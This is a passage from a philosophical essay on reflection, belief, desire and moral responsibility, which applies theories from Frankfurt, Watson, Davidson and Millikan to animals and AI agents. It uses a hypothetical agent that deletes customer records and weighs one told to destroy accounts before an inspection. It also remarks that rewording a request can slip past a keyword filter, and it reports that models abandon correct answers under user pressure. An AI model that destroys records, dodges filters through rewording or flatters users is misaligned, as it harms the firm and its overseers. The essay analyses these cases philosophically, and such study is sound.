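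Korsgaard disagrees with Frankfurt about wantons. She argues that a reflective person who acts on whatever desire he has at the moment treats that desire as a reason. He has therefore adopted a principle, and his commitment to it is a second-order volition. On her view, an adult can behave like a wanton without being one, so "I just did what I felt like" is a bad excuse.

Not everything people notice about themselves calls for a decision. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on Korsgaard, points out that we cannot decide whether to be mortal, though we may have to decide how to feel about it. Similarly, a goal calls for a decision only if the agent's reflection could affect whether it keeps or pursues that goal.

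Korsgaard also has to explain where reflection ends. She imagines a lawyer whose late client left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a more recent will that leaves the money to a worthless nephew, and is tempted to suppress it. The lawyer may ask whether her disapproval of dishonesty is really a reason, and decide that it is not, because suppressing the will would do more good. But she can then ask the same about doing good. Korsgaard answers, largely following Immanuel Kant, that a free agent must act on a principle she can regard as a law for herself. The principle depends on how the agent sees herself, perhaps as a friend, a member of a family or a member of the community of all rational beings.

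McDonald argued in 2010 that Korsgaard's approach leaves too little room for responsibility for immoral or imprudent acts, and suggested that Kantians consider Frankfurt's. Frankfurt allows a person to form second-order volitions on any grounds, including silly or vicious ones, so someone glad to be moved by spite can be as responsible as someone glad to be moved by kindness. An account of blame must allow for this, because people seem most at fault for a bad goal when they wholly approve of it.

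### Reasoning with oneself

Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) makes a related capacity the last of six conditions for being a person. A person must be rational, have states such as beliefs and desires, be treated as a person by others, be able to respond in kind, be able to communicate in words, and be conscious in a special way that Dennett interprets as self-consciousness. The first three conditions depend on one another, and each of the rest depends on those before it.

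Responding in kind requires beliefs or desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Dennett discusses a dog that scratched at the front door until its owner got up to let it out, then ran back and took his chair. The dog seems to have intended its owner to believe that it wanted to go out, but Dennett notes that it may only have learned that scratching brings its owner to the door. He also says that a programmer who writes in Fortran, an early programming language, does not communicate with the computer in the full sense, because the computer does not have to recognise what the programmer intends for the instructions to work. He leaves open whether some computer could recognise such intentions.

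Dennett connects self-consciousness with responsibility through reason-giving. Only someone who is aware of what he is doing can explain why he is doing it, and others can argue him out of it only if he can exchange reasons with them. Dennett thinks that anyone who cannot listen to reason about something is not responsible for it. He regards Frankfurt's second-order volitions as a case of the same exchange, in which a person tries to change his own desires by arguing with himself, or even threatening or bribing himself. Changing a desire with a pill would not count, because it bypasses his reason. Toribio makes much the same distinction between giving a student reasons and giving him electric shocks.

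Dennett does not think these conditions are sufficient, since they describe an ideal and any threshold below it would be arbitrary. He adds that evidence that someone knowingly and freely did wrong is also evidence that the wrongdoer is not a person. This seems too strong, because people who ignore a good reason may still be able to understand it, and we blame them because of that ability.

### The authority of second-order desires

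In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) agreed with Frankfurt that some desires are more truly a person's own than others, but denied that second-order desires explain this, because a second-order desire is only another desire. If a man craves a drug and also wants to abstain, his wish that the desire to abstain prevail adds one more desire to the conflict. Being second-order does not make that wish more his own than the craving. He may not even care whether it prevails, in which case he is a wanton about his second-order desires. Desires of any higher order have the same problem.

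Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. He wrote in 1971 that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary if it only meant refusing to go to a higher order. If it meant more, the commitment itself was the explanation and the orders of desire were not needed. Piper objects that nobody can simply decide that no questions remain, because a discerning person will doubt a suspect desire however firmly he has made up his mind.

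As Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". In his new account, he compared it to checking a sum, an example that MIT OpenCourseWare also discusses. Someone adding a column of figures could keep checking the total forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once he is confident that another check would give the same answer. Similarly, a person is wholehearted about a desire if he has no reservations about it and believes that more thought would not change his mind.

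This stops the regress, but the comparison is imperfect. Repeated checks are evidence that a total is right, whereas it is unclear what a person learns by repeatedly approving of the same desire. A fanatic may be wholehearted because he has never taken an objection seriously. His lack of doubt helps explain why we regard the goal as his, but it does not show that he has reflected on it well. Frankfurt later explained identification as satisfaction with a desire, which roughly means having no interest in changing it. Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that this fails too, because it still relies on the person's own attitudes to his desires.

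### Wanting and valuing

Watson replaced Frankfurt's higher and lower desires with a distinction between wanting and valuing. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees no value in doing it. A person's values are the aims and principles that he would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. Watson thinks a compulsive thief acts unfreely because his desire to steal operates independently of what he values.

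According to Watson, people deciding what to do usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on. They may settle on something they had not wanted before. They will then also want their desire to do it to prevail, but this second-order volition results from their judgment and does not give the goal its authority. They can question any of their values on the basis of others. They could not reject all of them at once, because then they would have no basis for judging anything.

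Watson's point weakens the parallel claim about goals at the same step where Toribio's argument about beliefs was weak. The woman who looked for soil was thinking about her plant, not her belief. Likewise, someone who asks whether a job is worth doing is thinking about the job, not her desire for it. If Watson is right, accountability for a goal requires the ability to judge what is worth pursuing, which need not involve second-order reflection. Such reflection is still useful when a desire persists against a person's judgment, as with the smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

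The ability to judge ends is also different from the ability to calculate. Watson contrasts a view he associates with David Hume, on which reason only works out how to satisfy desires, with Plato's view that reason also determines what is valuable. Suppose a software agent assigns a value of 10 to freeing some disk space and −100 to losing live data, and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a folder is live. The expected value of deleting the folder is

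10 − (0.02 × 100) = 8.

Leaving the folder alone is worth 0, which is less than deleting it, so the agent deletes it. If the agent had assigned −1,000 to losing the data instead of −100, deletion would be worth −10 and the agent would leave the folder alone. On the Humean view, reason can do this arithmetic but cannot determine which of the two figures is better. An agent that could only calculate might correct its sums or its estimate of the risk, but it could not consider whether it cared too little about the data.

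### Implanted desires

Suppose a hypnotist gives a man both a craving for a drug and a wish to be moved by that craving. The man fits Frankfurt's description of the willing addict, yet most of us would hesitate to blame him. Watson raised the problem in 1982 using the example of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions its citizens from infancy to want the lives it has planned for them. These citizens might well have second-order volitions and act on them. Conditioning can instil values as well as desires, so Watson's own earlier account has the same problem, as he acknowledged.

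Frankfurt had considered a similar case in a note to his 1971 essay. He wrote that if somebody deliberately turns the willing addict into an addict, both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who happen to flick different switches for the same light at the same moment, and who are each fully responsible for turning it on. The comparison shows that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. But it assumes that both people at the switches are responsible agents, and we doubt that the man under hypnosis is one.

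We cannot excuse him just because his desire came from outside, or we would have to excuse everyone, since we all get our first values from other people. Watson's discussion of upbringing suggests a better test, which is whether he agrees with the desire after considering it. Someone whose parents taught him that divorce is always wrong may still feel an aversion to it when he no longer sees any justification for staying married, and in that case the aversion is not one of his values. If he has considered the matter and still agrees with his parents, opposition to divorce is his own value, even though it came from them.

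In 1982, Watson suggested that indoctrination and brainwashing are troubling because they severely impair a person's capacity to examine his values critically and change them. Upbringing and training would then excuse someone only if they also severely impaired this capacity. Watson admitted that this distinction will remain unclear without a better account of practical reasoning. The hardest case is one in which a hypnotist gives a man a new desire and also implants the standards by which he judges his desires, so that reflection merely confirms them. An ordinary upbringing also instills such standards to some extent, but children usually meet friends and teachers who disagree with their parents. The man has had no chance to question his new desire when he first wakes up, but if he can understand the objections to it and still dismisses them all a year later, it becomes more reasonable to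 blame him.

### Bad goals without blame

The man's craving may ruin his health whether or not he is responsible for it, and it would be sensible to help him get rid of it. Calling a goal bad criticises its content, which does not imply that the agent is at fault. It also differs from saying that the goal is irrational or that the agent failed to achieve it. For example, a poisoner may succeed in killing his rival, and the plan may fit with everything else he believes and wants.

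Watson suggests that blame is partly a form of moral criticism and presupposes that its target can respond to reasons. He admits that his own reaction to a documentary about an American Nazi seems not to fit this, because he loathed the man without seeing him as someone he could have a moral discussion with. His loathing may be the element of blame that Talbert thinks does not depend on making the wrongdoer understand. Or it may be hatred of a dangerous person, which one could feel without thinking that he could have answered for his goals.

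### What the database agent would need

The agent that deleted the customer records had a harmless goal. Suppose instead that the employee tells it to delete the firm's accounts before an inspector arrives. This goal is bad, and the employee is at fault for setting it. A human assistant who complied would also be at fault, because she could have recognised that the goal was wrong and refused. Although the goal was not her idea, she would have adopted it by accepting the instruction.

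The same would be true of the agent only if it could judge whether destroying the accounts was worth doing at all. It would need to be able to reconsider its ranking of goals when someone explained why the accounts mattered. A ranking its makers had fixed in advance would not be enough, because a wanton can have a ranking too. A filter that blocked any request containing the word "inspector" would prevent this deletion, but the employee could get round it by asking the agent to clear out some old finance files. The agent would also need to be able to refuse or at least query the instruction, since otherwise its judgment could not affect what it did.

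The agent's training might have given it a more general goal of completing whatever task it receives. That would not automatically excuse the agent, any more than a strict upbringing excuses an adult. But if the training had left it unable to treat anything as a reason not to complete a task, it would be much like Huxley's citizens, and we could condemn the goal without blaming the agent for it. The agent would still have this excuse if it were skilled at finding and deleting the files, because even a wanton can be very good at working out how to get what it wants.

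## The view that unreflective systems have no real beliefs

Toribio and Frankfurt would both exempt a dog from blame, but neither denies that it believes or wants things. Some philosophers go further and hold that a creature or machine that cannot take a critical stance towards its own beliefs has no beliefs at all, and so none that could be false, badly supported or blameworthy. On this view, the dog that ran to the door when it heard the neighbour's key was not wrong about who was coming, because it had no belief about that.

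### The dog and the oak tree

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982). He discusses a story that Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog misses this and stands barking at the oak. Anyone watching would probably say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

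Davidson asks what exactly the dog thinks. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. A person who did not know this could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. But it is hard to make sense of asking which of these the dog believes. It is also unclear whether the dog can think of the oak as a tree. A person needs no fixed list of beliefs about trees to think about them, but someone who had no idea that they grow, have leaves or need water would not be thinking about trees.

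For Davidson, a belief gets its content from its place among many others, most of them true and roughly consistent. He concludes that irrationality is a disturbance within a largely reasonable set of beliefs, not a mere absence of reason. A creature or device without such a set, such as a kitchen thermometer, cannot be irrational.

He admits these considerations suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. The trouble may also lie in our vocabulary. If a dog sorts upright things into those that cats escape up and those they don't, it could have a definite belief that English has no neat sentence for.

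### The missing coin

Davidson's main argument is that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language.

Davidson supports the first step with an example about surprise. A man believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and finds no coin. A loud noise might startle a creature that had no beliefs, but the man's surprise takes more than believing in the coin at one moment and not at the next. He must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now finds, and so believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that nobody could have the stock of beliefs needed for any belief without being open to surprises of this kind. He does not claim that all thinking is self-conscious. A shopkeeper can believe that her shop is closed without thinking about that belief, as long as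 she has the concept of belief.

In the second step, Davidson argues that anyone with the concept of belief also has the idea of a world that does not depend on what she thinks, since beliefs can be true or false. Conversation supplies this idea, because two people can disagree only if they take themselves to be talking about the same thing. Davidson cannot see how else a creature could acquire it, but admits that he does not know how to prove there is no other way. He instead offers the analogy of a person bolted to the ground, who could tell the direction of a distant object but not how far away it was. Someone who could move around could work out the distance by sighting the object from two places. Similarly, two speakers responding to the same object give each other something like a second vantage point.

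An example that Davidson discusses casts doubt on his claim that the concept of belief requires language. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur finds a metal that will not soften in his fire. He paces, sits completely still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts. Davidson must therefore either deny that Arthur is surprised, which is difficult given how Arthur behaves, or accept that a creature without language can have the concept of belief.

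The first step has a gap too. Anyone with beliefs can plausibly run into something that changes her mind, and surprise, as Davidson defines it, plausibly involves a belief about one's earlier belief. But a creature might change its mind without comparing the old view with the new one. A dog that digs where it buried a bone and finds nothing may just stop digging and sniff elsewhere. Davidson would have to show that the dog has not changed a belief, which is the point in dispute.

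### Parrots and chess players

Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares a speaker with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but so is a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. In a sense, even a lump of iron classifies its surroundings, by rusting in some of them and not in others. A speaker who calls a ball red can also tell what follows from that claim and what the claim follows from. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". Brandom therefore thinks its response is not cognitive at all. He also holds that nobody could have only one concept, since understanding a concept means being able to connect it with others.

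These connections belong to a practice of giving and asking for reasons. In Brandom's terms, a speaker who says that the ball is red undertakes a commitment, and others may ask what entitles her to it. She might answer that she saw the ball in good light. If the lamp turns out to have been red, she loses her entitlement and ought to withdraw the claim. Challenging the parrot in this way would be pointless.

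A language model is a harder case than a parrot. It will write that a scarlet ball is red and that a red ball is not green, and it will justify these claims if asked. If making such connections were enough for having beliefs, a language model would seem to have them. Someone who denies that it does must say that it undertakes no commitments and only produces the words that a person with commitments would produce.

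The philosopher John Haugeland tried to explain what such a commitment involves. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical discussion of his work, takes chess as the central example. A player can recognise a piece of wood as a rook only because she knows the standards that make something a rook. Suppose she seems to see a rook move diagonally. Either somebody has made an illegal move, or the piece was a bishop, or she has misread the board. Haugeland thinks she perceives the game objectively only if she is committed to those standards and so refuses to ignore the conflict. Without that commitment, she could not regard anything she saw as a mistake.

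One difficulty is explaining where the commitment gets its authority. According to the philosopher Steven Crowell, Haugeland held that it comes only from the commitment itself. Crowell quotes an objection by Joseph Rouse, who used a comparison from Kierkegaard to argue that such a commitment has the authority of a monarch in a country where revolution is legitimate. If I can drop a standard whenever it becomes inconvenient, it hardly binds me. In chess, the obvious answer is that my opponent will not let me drop it, but then the commitment depends on other people, as it does in Brandom's account.

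### Rousse's six capacities

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, applies this line of thought to AI. He separates experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be a creature, from reflective self-consciousness, the ability to make up one's own mind about what to think and do. In his example, a cat that hears a tin opener and expects a meal has only experience. The cat experiences this expectation, but it cannot judge that the sound means food or ask whether that inference is good.

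For Rousse, a reflectively self-conscious person normally settles what she believes by looking at the world rather than by watching her own mind. Asked whether she believes that a food truck is closed, she will look at the truck. This gives Rousse an answer to a problem that Toribio faced, about the woman who looked for soil before accusing her roommate. The woman was attending to the floor and not to her belief, but on Rousse's account that is how a reflective person settles such a question. Unlike a sniffing dog, she can take the soil as a reason and use it to defend her conclusion.

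Rousse uses the term "epistemic answerability" for being able to answer for what one believes. It has six parts, which the food truck can illustrate:

1. The believer can follow the norms of a human practice, such as ordering food at a truck.
2. She can turn her experiences into a commitment about how things are. From the dark sky and the closing window, she judges that the truck is closed.
3. She can keep this commitment over time, as part of a continuing point of view.
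4. She can notice when it conflicts with new evidence or with her other commitments, for instance when the window opens again.
5. She can revise it if it proves to be mistaken, and is motivated to do so.
6. She can explain all of this to other people when they ask.

Nobody has to exercise these capacities all the time. Rousse says that people mostly act without reflecting until something goes wrong or someone objects. Toribio thought much the same, and her critical pop-out is close to the ability to notice conflicts. Rousse emphasizes persistence more than Toribio does, because others can ask someone to defend a claim only if that person is still the one who made it.

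Rousse thinks that current language models clearly fail. They often give way when a user challenges a correct answer, and training on human ratings encourages this by rewarding deference. A correction usually has no effect on the next conversation. When a model replies "You are right, I was mistaken", Rousse thinks it is producing a suitable reply for that point in the conversation, not withdrawing a claim because the world has shown it to be false.

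Some of these failings are matters of degree, and developers could reduce them. They could train a model to keep defending claims that the evidence supports, and give it a lasting record of its earlier claims to check against new information. Rousse himself proposes that designers aim to build systems that track commitments and detect conflicts between them. But he also requires an inner drive towards truth, and he offers no test for it. A future model that defended its correct claims, gave up its mistaken ones, and remembered both would do nearly everything on the list that an observer could check. It is hard to see what would then show that it lacked this drive.

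If the motive requires experience, the two forms of consciousness are less separate than they first appear. Rousse describes the six capacities as the elements of "giving a damn" about what is so, a phrase he takes from Haugeland. He later says that a system with the capacities of reflective self-consciousness but no experience would be a moral agent, yet could not give a damn, because it would have nothing at stake in being wrong. These claims are hard to reconcile. Either such a system would lack part of what makes a believer answerable, or giving a damn is not part of answerability.

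### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keshet (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Keshet separates thin normativity, which applies to anything whose output can be checked against a standard, from a stronger kind that involves justification and accountability. A thermometer that displays 22 degrees has only the thin kind. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning but not mistaken. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because her thought means something to her whether or not anyone interprets it. Keshet calls this kind of meaning intrinsic intentionality.

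The contrast is not quite as clear as this suggests, because the thermometer in the sunlit kitchen gave the wrong temperature for the room without malfunctioning. One may reply that the reading was wrong only by the standards of people who want to know how warm the kitchen is.

The argument about language models runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that bears commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
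3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

The conclusion follows without the third premise, which is meant to rebut the view that a model makes free choices because its output varies. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the program usually picks one partly at random. Suppose the agent in the database example gave "delete" a probability of 0.7 and "ask" a probability of 0.3. It would have consulted the employee in about three runs out of ten, but nobody would say it had thought more carefully in those runs. Keshet is right that the random draw is not a choice. However, if the agent weighed anything, it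 did so in computing those probabilities, so the point about sampling does not show that it weighed nothing.

The fourth premise needs other support, and Keshet appeals mainly to how the models learn. They learn statistical patterns in text, which relate tokens only to other tokens and not to things in the world. Models that also take in images still rely too heavily on text, and models that write out their reasoning produce each step in the same statistical way. Keshet adds that training never involves sampling. This is true of the first stage, in which a model learns to continue human text, but not of the later stage that Rousse mentions, in which developers reward or penalise answers the model has sampled.

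Even an accurate description of the mechanism would not settle the matter. One could describe everything in a person's brain as cells exciting and inhibiting one another, without mentioning reasons, and she might still respond to reasons. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and so needs to show why this mechanism rules it out. Keshet also says there is no evidence of a first-person perspective in these models, which is a weaker claim than that they have none.

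To those who credit a system with beliefs because this helps to predict it, Keshet replies that a useful description need not be true. Functionalists identify mental states by their causal role, but Keshet argues that behaving as a believer would does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Keshet accepts that an agent can be free even if its actions have causes, provided that it responds to reasons, but denies that language models do. To the objection that models can produce good moral arguments, Keshet replies that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People are often inconsistent in this way too. The important thing is how they respond when someone points it out, which for a model has to be tested.

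### Infants and animals

Babies and animals are the obvious counterexamples, because they seem to have beliefs and to get things wrong. *Davidson's Master Argument*, a critique that draws on developmental psychology, distinguishes several things that "the concept of belief" could mean. On a demanding reading, a child has the concept only if she understands that other people can have false beliefs, which most psychologists think happens at about age four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe what they say. If they do, Davidson is wrong that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Other psychologists think that children understand false beliefs before they can talk, in which case Davidson's other step, that the concept requires language, fails.

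A weaker reading requires only grasping that the world may not be as one takes it to be. This fits his remarks about surprise better, and babies seem to manage it. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn hid two toys behind a screen, one after the other, while babies as young as five months watched. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Primates that never learn a language also look longer when something violates their expectations. According to the critique, surprise therefore does not depend on language.

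Davidson could reply that the babies were only startled. A simple circuit can compare a predicted reading with the actual one and flash a light when they differ, and nobody would say that it has the concept of belief. This is a fair response to the experiments, but it makes his own view much harder to defend. If registering a mismatch is not surprise, a baby can expect two toys, find one, and correct its expectation without thinking about beliefs. It is then unclear why its expectation was not a belief.

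*Davidson's Master Argument* also objects that a creature must be able to have beliefs before it can have beliefs about them. In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson maintains that belief, desire, intention and the other attitudes can only emerge together. He adds that we have words for mindless nature and for thinking beings, but none for the half-formed minds in between. This is a reasonable account of a toddler, who will soon have the full set of attitudes, but it is less helpful for a dog, which stays in between all its life.

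Davidson also replies that it can be useful to credit something with beliefs it does not have. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's movements by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson's better explanation is that people with that desire designed and built the missile. He acknowledges that animals are different, because their behaviour is much more varied and we often have no better way to explain it. He is right that usefulness is not proof, but if our best explanation of what a dog does is that it believes something, that is at least some evidence that it has the belief.

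The agent that deleted the customer records also differs from the missile, because we cannot trace its mistake back to a designer as Davidson does with the missile. The agent's makers wanted it to complete tasks, but neither they nor the employee held the false belief that would explain the deletion, namely that the folder held a test copy. Davidson might still say that the agent's behaviour is not rich enough for belief. His essay leaves open whether anything about computers besides their origin prevents them from being rational.

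### What Toribio grants and Davidson denies

Malcolm had proposed a compromise much like Toribio's. He thought that a dog could believe that the cat went up the oak, but could not have the *thought* that it did, because this would require the dog to be aware of its own awareness. Davidson rejects the compromise. He agrees that language separates creatures that have the concept of a thought from those that do not, but he denies that creatures without the concept think at all.

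Davidson and Toribio would still agree about many cases. The woman who misjudged her front steps had a belief by Davidson's standard, because she had the concept of belief, even though nothing had prompted her to use it. Toribio calls her belief mindless but does not deny that it was a belief. Neither would blame a dog, but they disagree about whether the dog at the oak tree is wrong about where the cat is. Toribio thinks the dog can have a false belief without being at fault, while Davidson thinks it has no belief that could be false, reasonable or unreasonable.

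Rousse's view is closer to Toribio's than his talk of judgment suggests. He says that without a reflective standpoint there are no beliefs "in the full sense", which allows for beliefs in some lesser sense. He also grants that a cat has representations and deserves some moral consideration. If those representations can be wrong, he and Toribio may disagree about little more than the word "belief".

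We can exempt the dog from blame without accepting Davidson's stronger claim. If we did accept it, we could say only figuratively that a dog which ignored a strong scent had used its evidence worse than one which followed it. But Toribio has to explain something that Davidson does not. If the dog's belief is false, something must make it a belief about a cat and not just about a small, fast-moving shape, and something must make it false and not merely unhelpful. The dog cannot settle these questions by reflecting, and Haugeland, who gave an example about birds and butterflies, doubted that biological function could settle them either.

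## Standards for beliefs from function and selection

A dog barking at an oak cannot say whether its belief is about a cat or about a small, fast-moving shape. Many philosophers think it doesn't need to, because facts about its senses, training and ancestors settle what the belief is about. They want a naturalised account of content, a theory that explains what a state is about in terms of causes, information, function or selection. Such a theory cannot assume that someone is already interpreting the state, because that would assume what it is meant to explain. It must also allow for mistakes. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) points out that a state can be a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others.

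### Information cannot be false

The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever causes it. Cats regularly cause a certain state in the dog's brain, so that state is about cats. Suppose a small fox runs past in poor light and causes the same state. Intuitively, the dog has mistaken a fox for a cat. But if the state is about whatever causes it, it is about foxes too, and the dog correctly believes that a cat or a small fox has run past. Any other error would disappear in the same way, because whatever caused the state would become part of its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and Jerry Fodor made it well known.

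The problem also arises without errors. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat. Scott has made no mistake, but the simple theory implies that his thought is about cats or talk of dogs.

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a stricter relation, which he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is one:

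P(C | R) = 1.

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as nothing else in the neighbourhood rings doorbells. Dretske imagined that people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began ringing them too. A ring would then no longer indicate a visitor, so it could not indicate one falsely. Dretske concluded that indication is different from representation, because representations such as beliefs can be false.

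### What a state is for

Dretske's solution was to add the idea of a function. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever selection favoured things of its kind for doing. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A diseased heart still has this function even if it pumps badly. Similarly, if the dog's state has the function of indicating cats, it represents a cat even when the cause is a fox, and so it can be false. This is the basic idea of teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on what selection or training shaped it to do.

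Functions that come from natural selection can help explain how anything came to be about something in the first place, because natural selection has no intentions. A thermometer's function cannot help explain this, because it comes from people who want to know the temperature, and their desire is already about something.

Saying that a heart is "supposed to" pump does not mean that the heart has an obligation. Defenders of teleosemantics regard such standards as descriptive. Calling a heart defective means comparing it with what earlier hearts did that led them to spread through the population. This comparison does not imply anything about what anyone ought to do without a further premise, such as that the patient wants to live.

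Dretske noticed a difficulty with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down to sediment where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria will follow it upwards and die. The magnets have made a mistake only if their function is to indicate low oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so accurately, even though the bacteria died. Both functions fit the bacteria's evolutionary history, because the magnets helped them avoid oxygen by responding to the field.

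In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature's states can misrepresent only if the creature can learn. A dog can learn to recognise its owner by her step, her key, her smell and later the sound of her new car. No fixed list of sounds and smells covers everything that could come to trigger the dog's state of recognition, so that state must be about the owner. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so there is a complete list after all. The proposal also seems to imply that senses that work from birth can never misrepresent. By 1988 Dretske had apparently dropped learning as a general requirement, though he still held that only learned states have the kind of content that explains behaviour.

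### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan argued that to find out what a signal means, we should look at the mechanism that uses it, which she called its consumer. When a beaver sees danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the signal's consumers, the other beavers, dive. *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when circumstances make the response to it appropriate for the monkey's survival, so the calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively.

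Millikan's theory also covers signals inside a single animal. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Its visual system produces a signal, and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that aims and fires the tongue. Her account finds the content of the signal as follows:

1. The consumer has the function of feeding the frog, because that is how these mechanisms helped earlier frogs to survive.
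2. On the occasions when they fed a frog in the way that explains their survival, there was food where the frog snapped.
3. So the signal means, roughly, that there is frog food at that place now.

Suppose someone flicks a small lead pellet past the frog, and it snaps and swallows. Its eyes and tongue have worked as they should, but the signal was false. The signal can be false even if the frog doesn't think about it, or about anything else.

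The signal does not have to be true most of the time. Suppose a beaver loses 1 unit of energy by diving unnecessarily and 100 by ignoring a real predator. If p is the chance of danger after a splash, a beaver that stays put loses 100p on average and one that dives loses 1, so diving is better whenever p is above 0.01. Selection would favour beavers that dived even if nine splashes in ten were false alarms. The splash would still mean danger, because only real danger explains why diving was worth it. Dretske's indication requires a probability of one, but Millikan's account requires only that the signal was right often enough to be useful.

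One objection to Millikan's method is that it makes the content of the frog's signal too specific. A diseased fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy one with a crow standing beside it, so the signal would seem to mean "healthy food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing a signal with that meaning only if it were sensitive to signs of disease and of crows, which it is not.

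Karen Neander used a similar point about sensitivity to argue that the signal is not about food. A frog's eye does not respond to nutrition, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. It favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, so Neander thought the signal means that one of those is present. (The eye also responds to light reflected from them, but as a means of responding to the things themselves, so the signal is not about light.) On her account, the frog that swallows the pellet has seen it accurately, while a frog with brain damage that snaps at the experimenter's hand has misperceived the hand.

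It matters which theory is right, because the same snap is an error on one and not on the other. Neander's theory is more plausible about what the frog sees and fits better with how scientists explain vision, while Millikan's better explains why frogs have the signal. Some philosophers think that the signal's meaning is not definite enough to decide between the two, and that the problem disappears in creatures with separate beliefs and desires.

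### More kinds of function, and goals

Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics* (2018) relaxes several of these requirements. To represent things, a system must reliably produce some result in response to different inputs and in different conditions. It must also produce that result because of its history or design. The relevant history can be natural selection, individual learning, or the result's having helped the system to survive. The system's internal parts must also correlate with features of its surroundings or mirror how those features are arranged. Shea does not need to divide the system into producers and consumers, so his account is easier to apply to a brain where everything is connected to everything else. Some critics think the requirements are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers both when the temperature drops and when the light fades meets the first requirement, at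 least minimally.

David Papineau's version is the most useful for goals. He holds that selection or learning favoured a desire because it produced a certain effect, and that effect is what the desire is for. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition under which acting on the belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If I want food and go to the fridge, the belief I am acting on is that there is food in the fridge. If the fridge is empty, the belief is false and the desire goes unsatisfied.

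Papineau's account applies less clearly to a desire for sunny weather, which does nothing to make the weather sunny, or to a completely new desire, such as to bury a broken phone under a magnolia. He could answer that we build new desires out of concepts that already have content from their use in older ones. This would explain what the person wants, but not whether it is worth wanting. Selection can favour cruel desires as easily as kind ones, and the account would give us only the conditions that satisfy each.

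### Burge on accuracy

The philosopher Tyler Burge agrees that a perceiver can be wrong without reflecting, but doubts that the standard comes from natural selection. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that selection rewards what is useful, which is not the same as what is accurate. The beavers show why one might think so, since their splash succeeds as a warning system even though nine in ten warnings are false.

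Burge holds that perception has standards of its own. One is accuracy, which a perception fails to meet if it represents something that is not there. Another is whether the animal's perceptual system did as well as it could with the information available. A dog that mistakes a fox for a cat in bad light fails the first standard but may meet the second. Both standards apply whether or not the dog understands them.

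Millikan could reply that she never equated accuracy with usefulness. In her account, the splash is about danger because diving was useful when there was danger, and a useful false alarm is still false. I think this answers the charge that teleosemantics confuses the two. But Burge also complains that the theory is too liberal about what counts as representing, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as very influential. It would be strange to say the bacteria have a view of their surroundings because a magnet can kill them. Burge reserves perception for systems that can, for example, keep track of an object's size as it moves away and its image on the retina shrinks. His own view is less ambitious, however, because he does not try to explain representation in non-mental terms.

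### The yellow butterflies

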